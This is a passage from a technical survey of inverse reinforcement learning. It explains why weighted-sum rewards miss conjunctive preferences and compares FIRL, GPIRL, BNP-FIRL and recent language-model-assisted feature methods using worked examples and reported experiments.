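= (c + w_a + w_b) − (c + w_a) − (c + w_b) + c = 0.

Under H1, the same combination is 1 − (−2) − 0 + 0 = 3. The only change to the rewards that cannot be detected from the walker's behaviour is adding a constant to all four, which doesn't change this result. The errors of any weighted sum across the four cells must therefore account for a difference of 3, so at least one cell's reward is wrong by 0.75 or more.

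Now suppose the learner observes an unlimited number of choices by a walker with H1's preferences and β = 1, and picks the weights that make those choices most probable. Under a weighted sum, the softmax probability of a cell splits into a factor for red and a factor for blue:

P(a,b) = [exp(w_a·a) / (1 + exp(w_a))] × [exp(w_b·b) / (1 + exp(w_b))].

Each weight therefore depends only on how often the walker chooses a cell with that feature. The walker ends up near red 58.8% of the time and near blue 76.6% of the time, so

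w_a = log(0.588/0.412) ≈ 0.36 and w_b = log(0.766/0.234) ≈ 1.19.

| Cell | True reward | Fitted reward | Walker's choices | Choices the fit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 20.6% | 9.6% |
| red only | −2 | 0.36 | 2.8% | 13.8% |
| blue only | 0 | 1.19 | 20.6% | 31.6% |
| both | 1 | 1.54 | 56.0% | 45.0% |

The walker dislikes red on its own, but the fitted weight for red is positive, because almost all of the walker's visits to red are visits to "both".

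This error does no harm in the original place, because the apprentice walks to "both", which is also the best cell under the true reward. Researchers usually measure such losses by the expected value difference (EVD), which is how much true reward the apprentice can expect to lose by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. Here the EVD is 0. But in a new place with no blue objects, the apprentice must choose between "neither" and "red only". It walks to "red only", whose true reward is −2, and the EVD is 2.

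Matching how often the walker encounters each feature would not help either. A policy that follows the fitted probabilities is near red and near blue exactly as often as the walker, but it collects an average reward of 0.18 per step, compared with the walker's 0.50. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, that matching feature totals means matching value, holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features.

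The fitted weights also depend on where the learner watched the walker. If the place had contained no "both" cell, the best weights would have been −2 for red and 0 for blue, which fit the other three cells perfectly. The same walker would appear to like red in one place and hate it in another. An apprentice trained in the place without "both" cells would avoid them elsewhere, even though they are the walker's favourite.

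Bayesian inference does not prevent the mistake. With more observed choices, the posterior over the two weights narrows around 0.36 and 1.19, and the learner becomes almost certain that the walker likes red.

### Conjunctions, and how many there are

Two composite features are enough to represent H1 exactly. One is "near red AND near blue", with a weight of 1. The other is "near red AND NOT near blue", with a weight of −2. Each is true in only one cell, and both are false in the two cells with a reward of zero. The reward is still a weighted sum, so it keeps the conveniences of that form.

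Other lists give the same four rewards, such as one with a weight of −2 for "near red" and 3 for "near red AND near blue". The meaning of a composite feature's weight therefore depends on the other features on the list.

Giving the learner every conjunction and letting it find the weights becomes impractical as the number of atomic features grows. A conjunction can include each atomic feature, include its negation or leave it out, so M atomic features allow up to 3^M conjunctions. That is only 9 for the walker, counting the empty one, but about 3.5 billion for 20 atomic features.

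Objectworld, a standard test for IRL methods, shows how quickly the number of conjunctions grows. It is a grid scattered with coloured objects, and its reward has the same pattern as H1. In Choi and Kim's version, a state has a reward of 1 if it is close to both colour 1 and colour 2, −2 if it is close only to colour 1, and 0 otherwise. The atomic features have the form "the nearest object of colour i is less than j cells away". A 32 × 32 grid with four colours has 1,024 states and 128 of these features, which allow about 10⁶¹ conjunctions. Many are redundant, because anything less than 3 cells away is also less than 4 cells away. Even if we count only conjunctions that describe different ranges of distances, about 100 billion remain.

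A long list of conjunctions causes problems besides computing time. For almost every state, a long enough list contains a conjunction that singles it out, so the learner would in effect be inferring a separate reward for each state, with little reason to generalise from one to another. It could also explain any mistake by the expert with a conjunction specific to the state where the mistake happened. To avoid these problems, the learner has to find the few conjunctions that matter.

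### Building features from the demonstrations

One early response added new features one at a time. It extended maximum-margin planning (MMP), which looks for costs, or negative rewards, under which the demonstrated path is cheaper than every other path by a margin. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, call linearity arguably the most restrictive assumption of MMP. Their boosted version repeats five steps:

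1. Fit weights to the current features. Then lower the cost of every state off the demonstrated path, to make the alternatives more tempting.
2. Find the cheapest path on this map.
3. Label the states on the planner's path as positive examples and those on the demonstrated path as negative ones.
4. Train a classifier, such as a small decision tree, to tell the two groups apart.
5. Apply the classifier to every state, and add its output to the list as a new feature.

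The new feature raises the cost of the path the planner wrongly preferred, and the classifier extends this correction to similar states. Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on paths that people had drawn on aerial photographs. The only features were image brightness, five blurred copies of the image and a constant. No weighted sum of these separates roads from woods, and linear MMP planned almost straight lines. The boosted version matched human navigation well, and its first new feature was largely a road detector. On an off-road robot, the method started from hand-made features and 301 demonstrated stretches of driving. After a few rounds, it matched the operator's driving better than a cost system that engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing.

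Boosting adds features but never removes any, which matters when most of the original features are irrelevant. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presents a different method, called FIRL. It starts with a large collection of yes-or-no component features (another name for atomic features) and builds logical conjunctions of those relevant to the expert's behaviour.

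FIRL begins with no reward features, as Arora and Doshi describe, and alternates between two steps. The first step assigns each state a reward so that the demonstrated actions are optimal and the rewards stay as close as possible to what the current features can express. This is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared error subject to linear constraints. The second step builds a regression tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the component features that sorts the states into groups with similar rewards. Each group, or leaf, becomes a feature for the next round. *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that FIRL then looks for a smaller part of the tree that fits the rewards nearly as well.

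The test results on the path to a leaf form a conjunction. A tree for the walker could first test whether a cell is near red and, only if it is, test whether it is also near blue. Its three leaves are "NOT near red" with a reward of 0, "near red AND near blue" with 1, and "near red AND NOT near blue" with −2.

Trees can also be larger than necessary. Most tree-building programs start with the question that leaves the smallest squared error. For the walker's four cells, that question is blue, which leaves an error of 2.5, compared with 4.5 for red. The cells on each side of that split still have different rewards, so the tree needs a second question on both sides and ends up with four leaves instead of three. Each state belongs to exactly one leaf, so a tree needs a leaf for every combination of two independent preferences, even when their rewards add together. In one objectworld, Choi and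 Kim found that FIRL built 21 features for a reward that takes only three values.

The main test of FIRL was a simulated three-lane highway where the other vehicles drive at speed 1 and the learner can drive at up to speed 4. The "lawful" expert drives fast except in the right lane, and the "outlaw" expert drives fast except near police cars. Both preferences are conjunctions, since speed is bad only in combination with another feature. Levine and colleagues measured how often each learned policy chose a different action from the expert's.

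| Method | Lawful: disagreement | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: disagreement | Outlaw: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 2.41 | 0% | 2.38 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 2.31 | 24.2% | 2.38 |
| Boosted MMP, starting with one speed feature | 24.1% | 2.41 | 24.8% | 2.54 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 1.07 | 27.2% | 1.06 |
| Boosted MMP | 27.2% | 1.07 | 26.7% | 1.06 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 1.05 | 39.3% | 1.06 |
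| Random policy | 42.7% | 1.05 | 41.4% | 1.05 |

FIRL's disagreement rate is only slightly lower than MMP's, but their average speeds differ greatly. MMP's car drives a short distance, then slows to the speed of traffic and keeps that speed, while FIRL's drives almost as fast as the expert's. Abbeel and Ng's method does little better than choosing at random.

Boosting made almost no difference here because the irrelevant features overwhelmed the algorithm. Levine and colleagues also tried to help it by supplying only a speed feature at first and letting it add others. The resulting car matched the lawful driver's average speed exactly but sometimes sped in the right lane, the only thing that driver avoids. They suggest that boosted MMP misses such rules because its classifiers compare only two paths, whereas FIRL fits rewards over all the states at once. They ran this comparison themselves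 on a task that suits their method, so it is better evidence of why boosting struggles with irrelevant features than of how FIRL would rank on other tasks.

### A smooth reward with relevance weights

In 2011 Levine and colleagues published a second method, GPIRL, which builds no conjunctions. It treats the reward as an unknown function of the features and gives that function a Gaussian process prior. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the rewards of two states vary together. For states with feature values x and x′, the basic kernel is

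k(x, x′) = v exp(−½ Σ_k λ_k (x_k − x′_k)²).

Here v is the overall variance of the rewards, and λ_k is the relevance weight of feature k. If λ_k is zero, feature k has no effect on the reward, and if it is large, states that differ in feature k can have very different rewards.

Suppose both of the walker's relevance weights are 2. Then the correlation between two cells' rewards is e⁻¹, or 0.37, if the cells differ in one feature and 0.14 if they differ in both. Under this prior, the combination r(both) − r(red only) − r(blue only) + r(neither), which is always zero for a weighted sum, has a standard deviation of 2(1 − 0.37)√v. With v = 4 that is about 2.5, so H1's value of 3 is ordinary.

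GPIRL fits the rewards and the relevance weights together, by maximising

log P(D|r) + log P(r, λ, v).

The first term is the maximum-entropy likelihood, which allows the expert to make mistakes. The second term favours simple kernels and rewards that vary smoothly with the relevant features. It includes a penalty of Σ_k log(1 + λ_k), which pushes each feature's relevance weight λ_k towards zero unless the demonstrations support a larger value.

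GPIRL has to invert a covariance matrix, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states included. In large problems it therefore fits rewards only at the states the expert visited and some random others, then interpolates the rest. Smooth functions also fit sharp boundaries, such as "within 3 cells", poorly. When the features are continuous distances, GPIRL passes each one through an S-shaped curve that lets the reward change quickly near a learned threshold. The objective can have several peaks, especially with these curves, so Levine and colleagues restart the search from a few random points.

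GPIRL uses a Gaussian process prior but returns only the most probable reward function it can find, not a posterior over reward functions. The GPIRL paper points out that the variance of the Gaussian process could be used to avoid states whose reward is uncertain or to ask the expert for more demonstrations there, but GPIRL does neither.

In their objectworld, every object has an inner and an outer colour, and only two of the outer colours affect the reward. Each action has a 30% chance of sending the agent in a random direction. The researchers drew eight-step demonstrations from an imperfect expert, and compared GPIRL with FIRL and with maximum-entropy IRL using a weighted sum. In a 32 × 32 grid with two colours, GPIRL needed only 16 demonstrations to learn rewards that led to policies as good as those from the true reward. With 32 demonstrations, it continued to do so as the number of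 colours rose to 12 and the number of yes-or-no features to 768. The other two methods improved with more data but still did worse. A Laplace prior on the weights helped the weighted sum ignore irrelevant colours, but could not make it represent the conjunction.

### Readability, mistakes and new places

FIRL's output is easier to read because each feature is a logical condition that a person can check, although a list of 21 is less helpful. GPIRL's relevance weights show which features matter but not how they combine. If every reward changed sign, so that the walker liked red alone and disliked "both", the same relevance weights would fit the new rewards equally well, so one would have to look at the rewards themselves to find out what the walker wants.

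GPIRL handles mistakes in demonstrations much better than FIRL, which looks for a reward under which every demonstrated action is optimal. To explain the walker's three choices, FIRL would have to make "neither" as good as "both", losing the preference for "both". With more features available, FIRL can build a conjunction around the place where a mistake happened. Levine and colleagues saw this in objectworld, where FIRL produced an overly complex reward under which the imperfect expert appeared optimal.

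The simulated experts in these tests followed the maximum-entropy model that GPIRL assumes, which gave it an advantage over FIRL. Its results with human drivers are therefore more persuasive. People demonstrated a policy of driving as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic when within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. GPIRL performed about as well with their demonstrations as with simulated ones, and recovered the policy more accurately than the other methods.

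Both methods define the reward in terms of features, so it can be applied in any environment that has those features. Levine and colleagues present this as a main purpose of FIRL's features. In the later tests, GPIRL transferred better. With simulated demonstrations and yes-or-no features, it was only modestly better than the other methods on the highway where it had learned, but far better on new highways. A comparison of IRL methods that tests only the original environment can therefore miss serious errors that appear in new environments.

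Neither method can learn about a combination of features that never occurs. If the demonstrations come from a place without blue, FIRL has no basis for testing for blue and gives "both" the same −2 as "red only". GPIRL predicts −2 exp(−λ_b/2) for "both", where λ_b is the relevance weight of blue, but the walker's choices provide no information about λ_b.

Levine and colleagues say they chose tasks that are hard for weighted sums, and they expect maximum-entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL when someone already knows the right features. A weighted sum is still a sensible first choice when the features are few and well understood, as long as one tests it in places where they occur in new combinations. When the combinations are unknown, FIRL provides readable conjunctions but does not tolerate the expert's mistakes. GPIRL tolerates mistakes but does not provide readable conjunctions. Choi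 and Kim aimed for both readability and tolerance by keeping the softmax model of the expert and putting a prior on the conjunctions.

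## Learning conjunctions of features under a prior

BNP-FIRL, which Choi and Kim published in 2013, treats the list of conjunctions as another unknown. The learner starts with a prior over which conjunctions are on the list, how many there are, and their weights, then samples whole lists from the posterior. BNP stands for "Bayesian nonparametric", which here means that the number of conjunctions doesn't have to be chosen in advance.

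### The Indian buffet process

A table of zeros and ones, Z, can represent a list of conjunctions. It has a row for each atomic feature and a column for each conjunction, and a 1 means that the feature appears in that conjunction. A person supplies the M atomic features, so the table has M rows, but it could have any number of columns. Choi and Kim therefore need a probability distribution over tables with no limit on their width.

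The Indian buffet process is such a distribution. *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models* (Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich, 2006) explains it with customers who choose in turn from a buffet of infinitely many dishes. The first customer takes a number of dishes drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α. Customer i takes each previously tried dish with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then tries a number of new dishes drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α/i. In BNP-FIRL, the customers are atomic features and the dishes are conjunctions.

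Suppose α = 1 and there are three atomic features, near red, near blue and near green. If the first draw is 2, near red goes into two conjunctions, φ₁ and φ₂. Near blue then goes into each with probability 1/2. Suppose it goes into both, and the draw for new conjunctions is 0. Each conjunction now has two members, so near green goes into each with probability 2/3. If it goes into φ₂ only, and the last draw is also 0, the finished table has two columns.

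The rule m/i comes from a limit. Imagine only K conjunctions, each with its own unknown probability of including an atomic feature, and give that probability a Beta(α/K, 1) prior. If m of the first i − 1 atomic features are in a conjunction, the next one goes in with probability

(m + α/K) / (i + α/K).

As K grows, this approaches m/i for conjunctions that already have members. Each empty conjunction has a tiny chance of gaining its first member, but there are so many of them that about α/i do. The order of the atomic features does not affect the distribution if we ignore the order of the columns.

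### From the table to a reward

The full model has four unknown parts. The table Z shows which atomic features belong to which conjunction, and a second table, U, shows whether each feature is negated in its conjunction. The vector x shows which atomic features are in use. If x is 0 for an atomic feature, that feature drops out of every conjunction, whatever Z contains. The vector w gives each conjunction a weight.

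The table below completes the example.

| Atomic feature | In use (x) | In φ₁ (Z) | Form in φ₁ (U) | In φ₂ (Z) | Form in φ₂ (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near red | yes | yes | as it stands | yes | as it stands |
| near blue | yes | yes | as it stands | yes | with NOT |
| near green | no | no | no effect | yes | no effect |

The "near green" feature is not used, so φ₁ is "near red AND near blue" and φ₂ is "near red AND NOT near blue". With weights of 1 and −2, these features give H1, the walker's true reward.

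In general, the reward is a weighted sum of the conjunctions, and with the full softmax likelihood the posterior is

p(x, Z, U, w | D) ∝ P(D|r) p(x) p(Z) p(U) p(w).

The prior on U is a fair coin toss for each entry. The weights are independent, and the user chooses their distribution.

### How the prior keeps the list short

The parameter α controls the number of conjunctions, which averages α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) for M atomic features. This average grows slowly with M. When α = 1, it is 1.8 for three atomic features and 5.4 for 128.

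However, α does not keep the conjunctions themselves short. The formula that Ghahramani and colleagues derive for the probability of a table implies that the expected number of conjunctions with exactly m members is α/m. There are α with one member, α/2 with two, and so on up to M members, so long conjunctions are only slightly rarer than those with one member fewer. With 128 atomic features, conjunctions average about 24 members whatever α is, which is too many for a readable list.

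The vector x prevents this. If only three of the 128 atomic features are in use, no conjunction can have more than three working members, and the average falls to 1.6. Each entry of x is 1 with probability κ, and κ has a Beta(b₁, b₂) prior (Choi and Kim write β₁ and β₂), so a small b₁ and a large b₂ favour leaving most atomic features out. Even with b₁ = b₂ = 1, the prior discourages adding a feature when few are in use. If three of the other 127 atomic features are in use, the prior odds of using one more are 4 to 125, so the learner would favour including it only if the demonstrations were over 31 times as probable with it as without it.

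Negation adds a milder penalty. A conjunction with n members has 2ⁿ possible patterns of negation, all equally probable, so each extra member halves the prior probability of any particular pattern.

### One sweep of the sampler

Choi and Kim sample from the posterior with MCMC, changing one part of the model at a time and going through every part once per sweep. Suppose that, for the walker's three choices with β = 1 and two atomic features, the current list gives "near red AND near blue" a weight of 1 and "near red" a weight of −2. Cells near both colours then have a reward of −1, and the likelihood is 0.0086, compared with 0.0646 under H1.

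1. Resample x. For each atomic feature, the sampler compares the likelihood with the feature in use and out of use, and multiplies each by its prior weight. Dropping near blue would turn both conjunctions into "near red" and lower the likelihood to 0.0066. With b₁ = b₂ = 1, the prior odds favour keeping it by 2 to 1, so it stays in use with probability 0.72.
2. Resample U. Putting a NOT before near blue in the first conjunction would lower the likelihood, so near blue stays as it is with probability 0.88. Near blue is not in the second conjunction, so its setting there has no effect on the reward and the sampler in effect tosses a coin. Suppose the coin gives NOT.
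3. Resample Z. If a conjunction has n other members, the prior odds of including an atomic feature are n to M − n. For near blue and the second conjunction, these odds are even. Including it gives "near red AND NOT near blue", which turns the list into H1, so the sampler includes it with probability 0.88. If the coin in step 2 had come up the other way, this probability would have been 0.29.
4. Propose new conjunctions. For each atomic feature, the sampler draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean α/M and proposes that many new conjunctions with this feature as their only member. It takes their weights and NOTs from the prior and accepts them with probability min(1, likelihood ratio). Later sweeps can add more members.
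5. Propose new weights. The sampler moves each weight by a small Gaussian step and accepts or rejects the move. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 2, it would accept a change in H1's weight for "near red AND near blue" from 1 to 1.5 with probability 0.92.

The printed algorithm has two problems that matter for implementation. First, Choi and Kim's text gives the mean in step 4 as α/m, where m is the atomic feature's position in the list, while their pseudocode gives α/M. The derivation by Ghahramani and colleagues supports α/M. Second, the list of conjunctions can never shrink if the steps are followed as printed, because step 3 skips any atomic feature that is a conjunction's only member and step 4 only adds columns. The acceptance rule is correct if the new conjunctions replace those whose only member is that atomic feature, which also makes deletion possible.

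The sampler needs a lot of computation because almost every change requires planning again. With 128 atomic features and four conjunctions, a sweep tries up to about 1,300 changes. Some changes, such as a NOT on an unused atomic feature, don't affect the reward and so need no planning.

The single-entry changes also make it hard for the sampler to move between equivalent lists. For example, the nested list for H1, with −2 for "near red" and 3 for "near red AND near blue", is equivalent to the list with weights of 1 and −2. With α = 1, the buffet process and the coin tosses make the nested list twice as probable as the other, but its larger weights are less probable under a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 2, which makes it about three quarters as probable overall. A good sampler would therefore visit both lists.

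To get from H1's original list to the nested one, the sampler might first remove "NOT near blue" and then adjust the weights. The removal alone gives the example's starting list, which fits worse. With three choices as data, the sampler makes this removal with probability 0.12. With 30 choices in the same proportions, the probability is about 1 in 550 million. The list obtained from a chain may therefore depend on where the chain started.

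Samples contain different numbers of conjunctions, so one cannot average their lists of conjunctions. Choi and Kim average the rewards instead and use this posterior mean to choose a policy. When they want a readable list, they show the sample with the highest posterior density.

### Objectworld and the highway

Choi and Kim first tested BNP-FIRL on 32 × 32 objectworlds, where the reward has the same pattern as H1, with colours 1 and 2 in place of red and blue. A cell is near colour 1 if it is less than 3 cells away, and near colour 2 if it is less than 2 cells away. Each action fails 30% of the time. They generated ten random grids and gathered trajectories of 20 steps in each. To test whether the learned reward transferred, they generated ten new grids for each training grid. They measured the expected value difference, averaged over all states.

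When the expert was optimal, BNP-FIRL lost less value than FIRL and about as much as GPIRL. Choi and Kim attribute the advantage over FIRL mainly to overlapping features. Several conjunctions can hold in one state and their weights add up, which FIRL's trees do not allow. BNP-FIRL needed four conjunctions, while FIRL needed 21. With the ε-greedy expert (ε = 0.2), BNP-FIRL did better than both FIRL and GPIRL. Besides the softmax likelihood, one possible reason is that the true reward was a sum of two conjunctions, a form that BNP-FIRL assumes and GPIRL does not.

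On the simulated highway, the expert drove as fast as possible but avoided speeds 3 and 4 within a distance of 2 from a police vehicle. The learner had 31 atomic features for speed, lane and the distance to the nearest vehicle of each kind, and saw 200 steps of optimal driving. BNP-FIRL again did better than FIRL and slightly worse than GPIRL. The rewards that BNP-FIRL and GPIRL learned looked very similar to the true reward, while FIRL's looked very different.

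*Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* independently tests BNP-FIRL under less favourable conditions. Each grid cell has a random reward, and the atomic features describe only the cell's coordinates, so there are no meaningful conjunctions to find. The paper's text reports that BNP-FIRL was consistently better than GPIRL at predicting the expert's actions, but the detailed results show GPIRL ahead in standard MDPs where actions never failed. GPIRL was also the fastest method in all four settings.

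The same study found that the posterior mean predicted actions significantly better than the highest-density sample did. BNP-FIRL's errors grew with the number of goals. In 4 × 4 grids, the learned policy chose a wrong action in 23% of cases with one goal and 50% with four. Random choice among the five actions would be wrong 80% of the time. Replacing the mean with a neural network that combined the sampled rewards cut the four-goal error to 47% but slightly raised the one-goal error.

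### Reading the objectworld list

The four conjunctions that Choi and Kim print for one objectworld are short enough to check by hand.

| Conjunction | Weight |
|---|---|
| colour 1 within 3 AND colour 2 within 2 | 8.61 |
| colour 1 within 3 AND NOT colour 2 within 2 | −11.53 |
| colour 1 within 3 AND NOT colour 2 within 2 AND colour 3 within 9 | −7.29 |
| NOT colour 3 within 9 | 0.51 |

The first two are exactly the conditions in the true reward. The scale of the rewards is several times too large, which is harmless because β can compensate for it. The ratios between the rewards matter more, and the true ratio of the reward for good cells to the reward for bad ones is 1 to −2.

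Colour 3 is not part of the true reward, but it appears in two of the four conjunctions. Seeing its effect requires adding up the weights that apply in each kind of cell.

| | Colour 3 within 9 | Colour 3 farther away |
|---|---|---|
| Near colours 1 and 2 | 8.61 | 9.12 |
| Near colour 1 only | −18.82 | −11.02 |
| Any other cell | 0 | 0.51 |

Where colour 3 is within 9 cells, the ratio is 1 to −2.2, close to the true ratio. Elsewhere it is 1 to −1.2, or 1 to −1.3 measured from the 0.51 that an ordinary cell gets there. According to this list, the expert minds being near colour 1 alone much less when colour 3 is far away, a preference the true expert does not have.

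A likely explanation is that an optimal expert avoids the bad cells. The demonstrations then show that these cells are bad enough to walk around, but give little information about how bad they are, so the penalty can vary from region to region without lowering the likelihood much.

The error could still change an apprentice's behaviour. Suppose a short cut crosses two bad cells and reaches the good ones three steps sooner. If we ignore discounting, the short cut loses 4 and gains 3 under the true reward, so it is a mistake. Under the learned reward, far from colour 3, the loss is about 2.7 times the value of a step in a good cell. This is less than the value of the three steps gained, so the apprentice would take the short cut.

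The list is only one sample, so the full posterior might give colour 3 less importance. One could check by counting the samples that use colour 3 and measuring how much the penalty varies with it. Without that check, a reader cannot tell which of the printed conditions the expert cares about and which the sampler picked up by chance.

### Taxi drivers in San Francisco

The third experiment used real driving data. Choi and Kim selected 500 trips by ten taxis, totalling 1,137 miles, from the GPS records of 500 San Francisco taxis. They modelled the city as a network of 20,531 road segments, where a driver chooses the next segment at each junction. Every segment has a negative reward until the driver reaches the destination. The destination differs from trip to trip, but the conjunctions and their weights are the same for all trips. The 18 atomic features describe the road's type, speed limit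 and number of lanes, whether it is one-way, and the angle of the turn.

The researchers tested each method on the trips with five-fold cross-validation. They measured how many turns it predicted correctly and how much of the distance its predicted route shared with the real one. The table gives both measures with standard errors.

| Method | Turns (%) | Route (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06 ± 0.14 | 32.91 ± 0.21 |
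| Weights set from feature counts | 83.79 ± 0.21 | 43.42 ± 0.23 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, atomic features | 80.27 ± 0.67 | 42.80 ± 1.07 |
| MAP Bayesian IRL, atomic features | 84.97 ± 0.58 | 46.87 ± 0.92 |
| BNP-FIRL, highest-density sample | 86.22 ± 0.24 | 48.42 ± 0.54 |
| BNP-FIRL, posterior mean | 86.28 ± 0.18 | 48.70 ± 0.70 |

BNP-FIRL came first on both measures, but the gain from conjunctions is small. It beat MAP Bayesian IRL on the atomic features by 1.3 percentage points for turns and 1.8 for routes, or about 2.2 and 1.6 standard errors if the errors are treated as independent. A simple rule that sets the weights by counting how often drivers used each kind of road and turn did better than maximum-entropy IRL.

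The learned list helps explain the small gain, since six of its nine entries involve only one atomic feature. The largest penalties are −2.40 for a hard left turn, −1.98 for most turns on a highway except a soft right, which drivers use to take an exit, and −1.38 for a speed limit above 40 mph. These drivers' preferences are mostly additive, so a weighted sum of the atomic features already captures much of them.

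Choi and Kim conclude from the list that drivers prefer primary streets, with a weight of −0.11, to highways, with −0.27, and point out that the trips averaged only 2.27 miles. The weights support this comparison, but they are all penalties, so a road that matches no conjunction scores better than either. For example, driving straight along a one-way secondary street with a limit of 30 to 40 mph incurs no penalty.

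The highway conjunction also includes "NOT a secondary street", which is redundant because a segment has only one type. Removing this condition would not change the reward or the likelihood, and the prior only mildly favours removing it. Anyone who shows such a list to a person should simplify it first.

### What conjunctions leave out

BNP-FIRL can only combine the atomic features it is given, so a person must supply every relevant one. The method gives no warning when one is missing. For example, the taxi features do not include the length of a road segment, so a long segment gets the same reward as a short one of the same kind. The prior makes it safer to supply too many atomic features than too few, although each extra one adds computation.

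Thresholds are fixed too. The highway features cover distances from 0 to 5, so no conjunction could represent a driver slowing down 7 units away from the police. With a finer set of thresholds, the learner could find the right one, but it would have many nearly identical atomic features to choose from.

The model has no OR, so it represents one as a weighted sum of conjunctions. "Near red OR near blue" takes three terms with weights of equal size, adding "near red" and "near blue" and subtracting "near red AND near blue" so that cells near both do not count twice. Negation sometimes gives a shorter form. In the walker's example, a penalty on "NOT near red AND NOT near blue" produces the same behaviour with a single conjunction. The highway expert's rule also contains an OR, since the police vehicle may be a car or a motorcycle. It can be written as a penalty for speeding and an equal bonus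 for "speeding AND NOT near a police car AND NOT near a police motorcycle". Sums of conjunctions can express any reward that depends only on the atomic features, but the list of conjunctions may be long, and the prior gives long lists lower probability.

The conjunctions also describe only the current state, so they cannot represent a preference for visiting red before blue unless the state records where the agent has been.

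Planning is the main obstacle in large problems. In the taxi data, nearly every trip has its own destination and so its own MDP. With 18 atomic features, nine conjunctions and 400 training trips, one sweep could require solving up to about 150,000 planning problems on the road network. ValueWalk avoids planning, but its method does not suit rewards made from a few conjunctions.

### Features and programs from language models

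Work on readable rewards has continued. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) lists methods that learn rewards as decision trees or logical formulas, and warns that these forms can reduce performance. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2021), a person outlines the reward as a computer program, and demonstrations determine the low-level details. More recent methods have a language model write the features, which addresses BNP-FIRL's dependence on a person to supply them.

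*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li et al., 2024) adds features one at a time. Its method, ALGAE, uses maximum-entropy IRL to fit weights for the current features, then computes the best trajectory under the resulting reward. It gives a language model this trajectory and the human's demonstration, and asks for the one feature that best explains the difference and code to compute it. The cycle repeats until the two trajectories are close.

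The researchers tested ALGAE on simulated and real robots, including an arm that had to carry a cup of coffee without passing over a laptop. They scored each trajectory from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. When the goal moved to a new place, ALGAE scored 0.90 on the laptop task, compared with 0.63 for a reward written entirely by the language model. On a similar task of keeping the cup away from a person, the two scored the same. The stopping test used the true features, which a real learner would not have.

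ALGAE's stated goal is to find the features and weights with the highest posterior probability, but it assumes a uniform prior on the weights and returns a single answer. The reward is a weighted sum of features proposed by a language model, so it can include a conjunction only if the model writes one as a feature. The instructions for one of the robots specify continuous features instead of yes-or-no ones.

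*ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2024) divides the work similarly. A vision-language model writes the feature code from a task description and pictures of a demonstration, and maximum-entropy IRL sets the weights. The method compares the average feature totals of the learned behaviour with those of the demonstrations, and the vision-language model uses the differences to revise the features. ELEMENTAL outperformed EUREKA, a system in which a language model writes the whole reward, on eight of nine simulated robot tasks. When a four-legged robot had to run backwards instead of forwards, ELEMENTAL scored 9.30 and EUREKA 5.62.

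The results suggest that language models are better at identifying relevant features than at setting their weights, although both studies used GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. ELEMENTAL took an average of 168 minutes per task, compared with 68 for EUREKA. Chen and colleagues report that ELEMENTAL performs worse when the demonstrations are poor. Like ALGAE, ELEMENTAL produces one set of features and weights, with no posterior.

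*Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model in a role close to that of x in BNP-FIRL. The model reads or hears an instruction and marks each component of the state as relevant or irrelevant. Training then penalises a reward function that responds to irrelevant components. The mask is binary for each component, whereas the posterior over x would give a probability.

Other methods have a language model write the whole reward. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) starts with a set of reward programs that the language model writes from the demonstrations. It scores each program by how well the program separates the expert's states from those of a random agent, then has the language model rewrite promising programs after seeing their mistakes. Code can contain AND, OR and thresholds of any size, so it avoids several of BNP-FIRL's limits.

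In 20 grid-world tasks, eight expert trajectories per task were enough for GRACE's programs to score every expert state above every negative state in the test data. Even so, in a task that involved opening a matching door, an agent trained on the learned reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for one trained on the true reward. GRACE also performed poorly on states made up of many numbers, such as those of a simulated humanoid.

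GRACE picks programs to rewrite with probability proportional to the exponential of their score, keeps only the best programs after each round, and returns the single best one at the end. The first step resembles sampling from a posterior, but the surviving programs do not represent uncertainty about the reward because GRACE discards the weaker ones. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) is further from the original problem, since it uses a few demonstrations to improve the written instructions of a vision-language model that scores behaviour, rather than inferring a reward function from scratch.

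Two recent methods do keep a posterior, though not over reward features. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to write programs that might describe how an agent makes decisions, then uses Bayes' theorem to weight them by how well they predict the agent's actions. Such a program describes behaviour directly, so it doesn't necessarily specify what the agent would want in a different environment. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) is closer to Bayesian IRL, because its hypotheses are about the agent's preferences and it updates their probabilities after each action. But it uses a language model both to propose the hypotheses and to estimate how likely each action is under each one, instead of computing this likelihood from Q*, and it can't find a preference that the model doesn't propose.

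A language model could propose atomic features, and a method like BNP-FIRL could then infer which conjunctions of them matter. ALGAE and ELEMENTAL both show the demonstrations to the language model before it proposes features. If a learner then computed a posterior from the same demonstrations, it would use the evidence twice, and the posterior would look more certain than it should. Proposing the features from the task description alone, or from demonstrations not used for inference, would avoid this.

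## Rewards that depend on the order of events

Suppose the task is to fetch a key and then open a door. Reaching the door should earn a reward only if the agent already has the key. If the state records only the agent's location, arriving with the key and arriving without it are the same state, so every conjunction of current-state features gives them the same reward. A reward that depends on earlier events as well as the current state is called non-Markovian.

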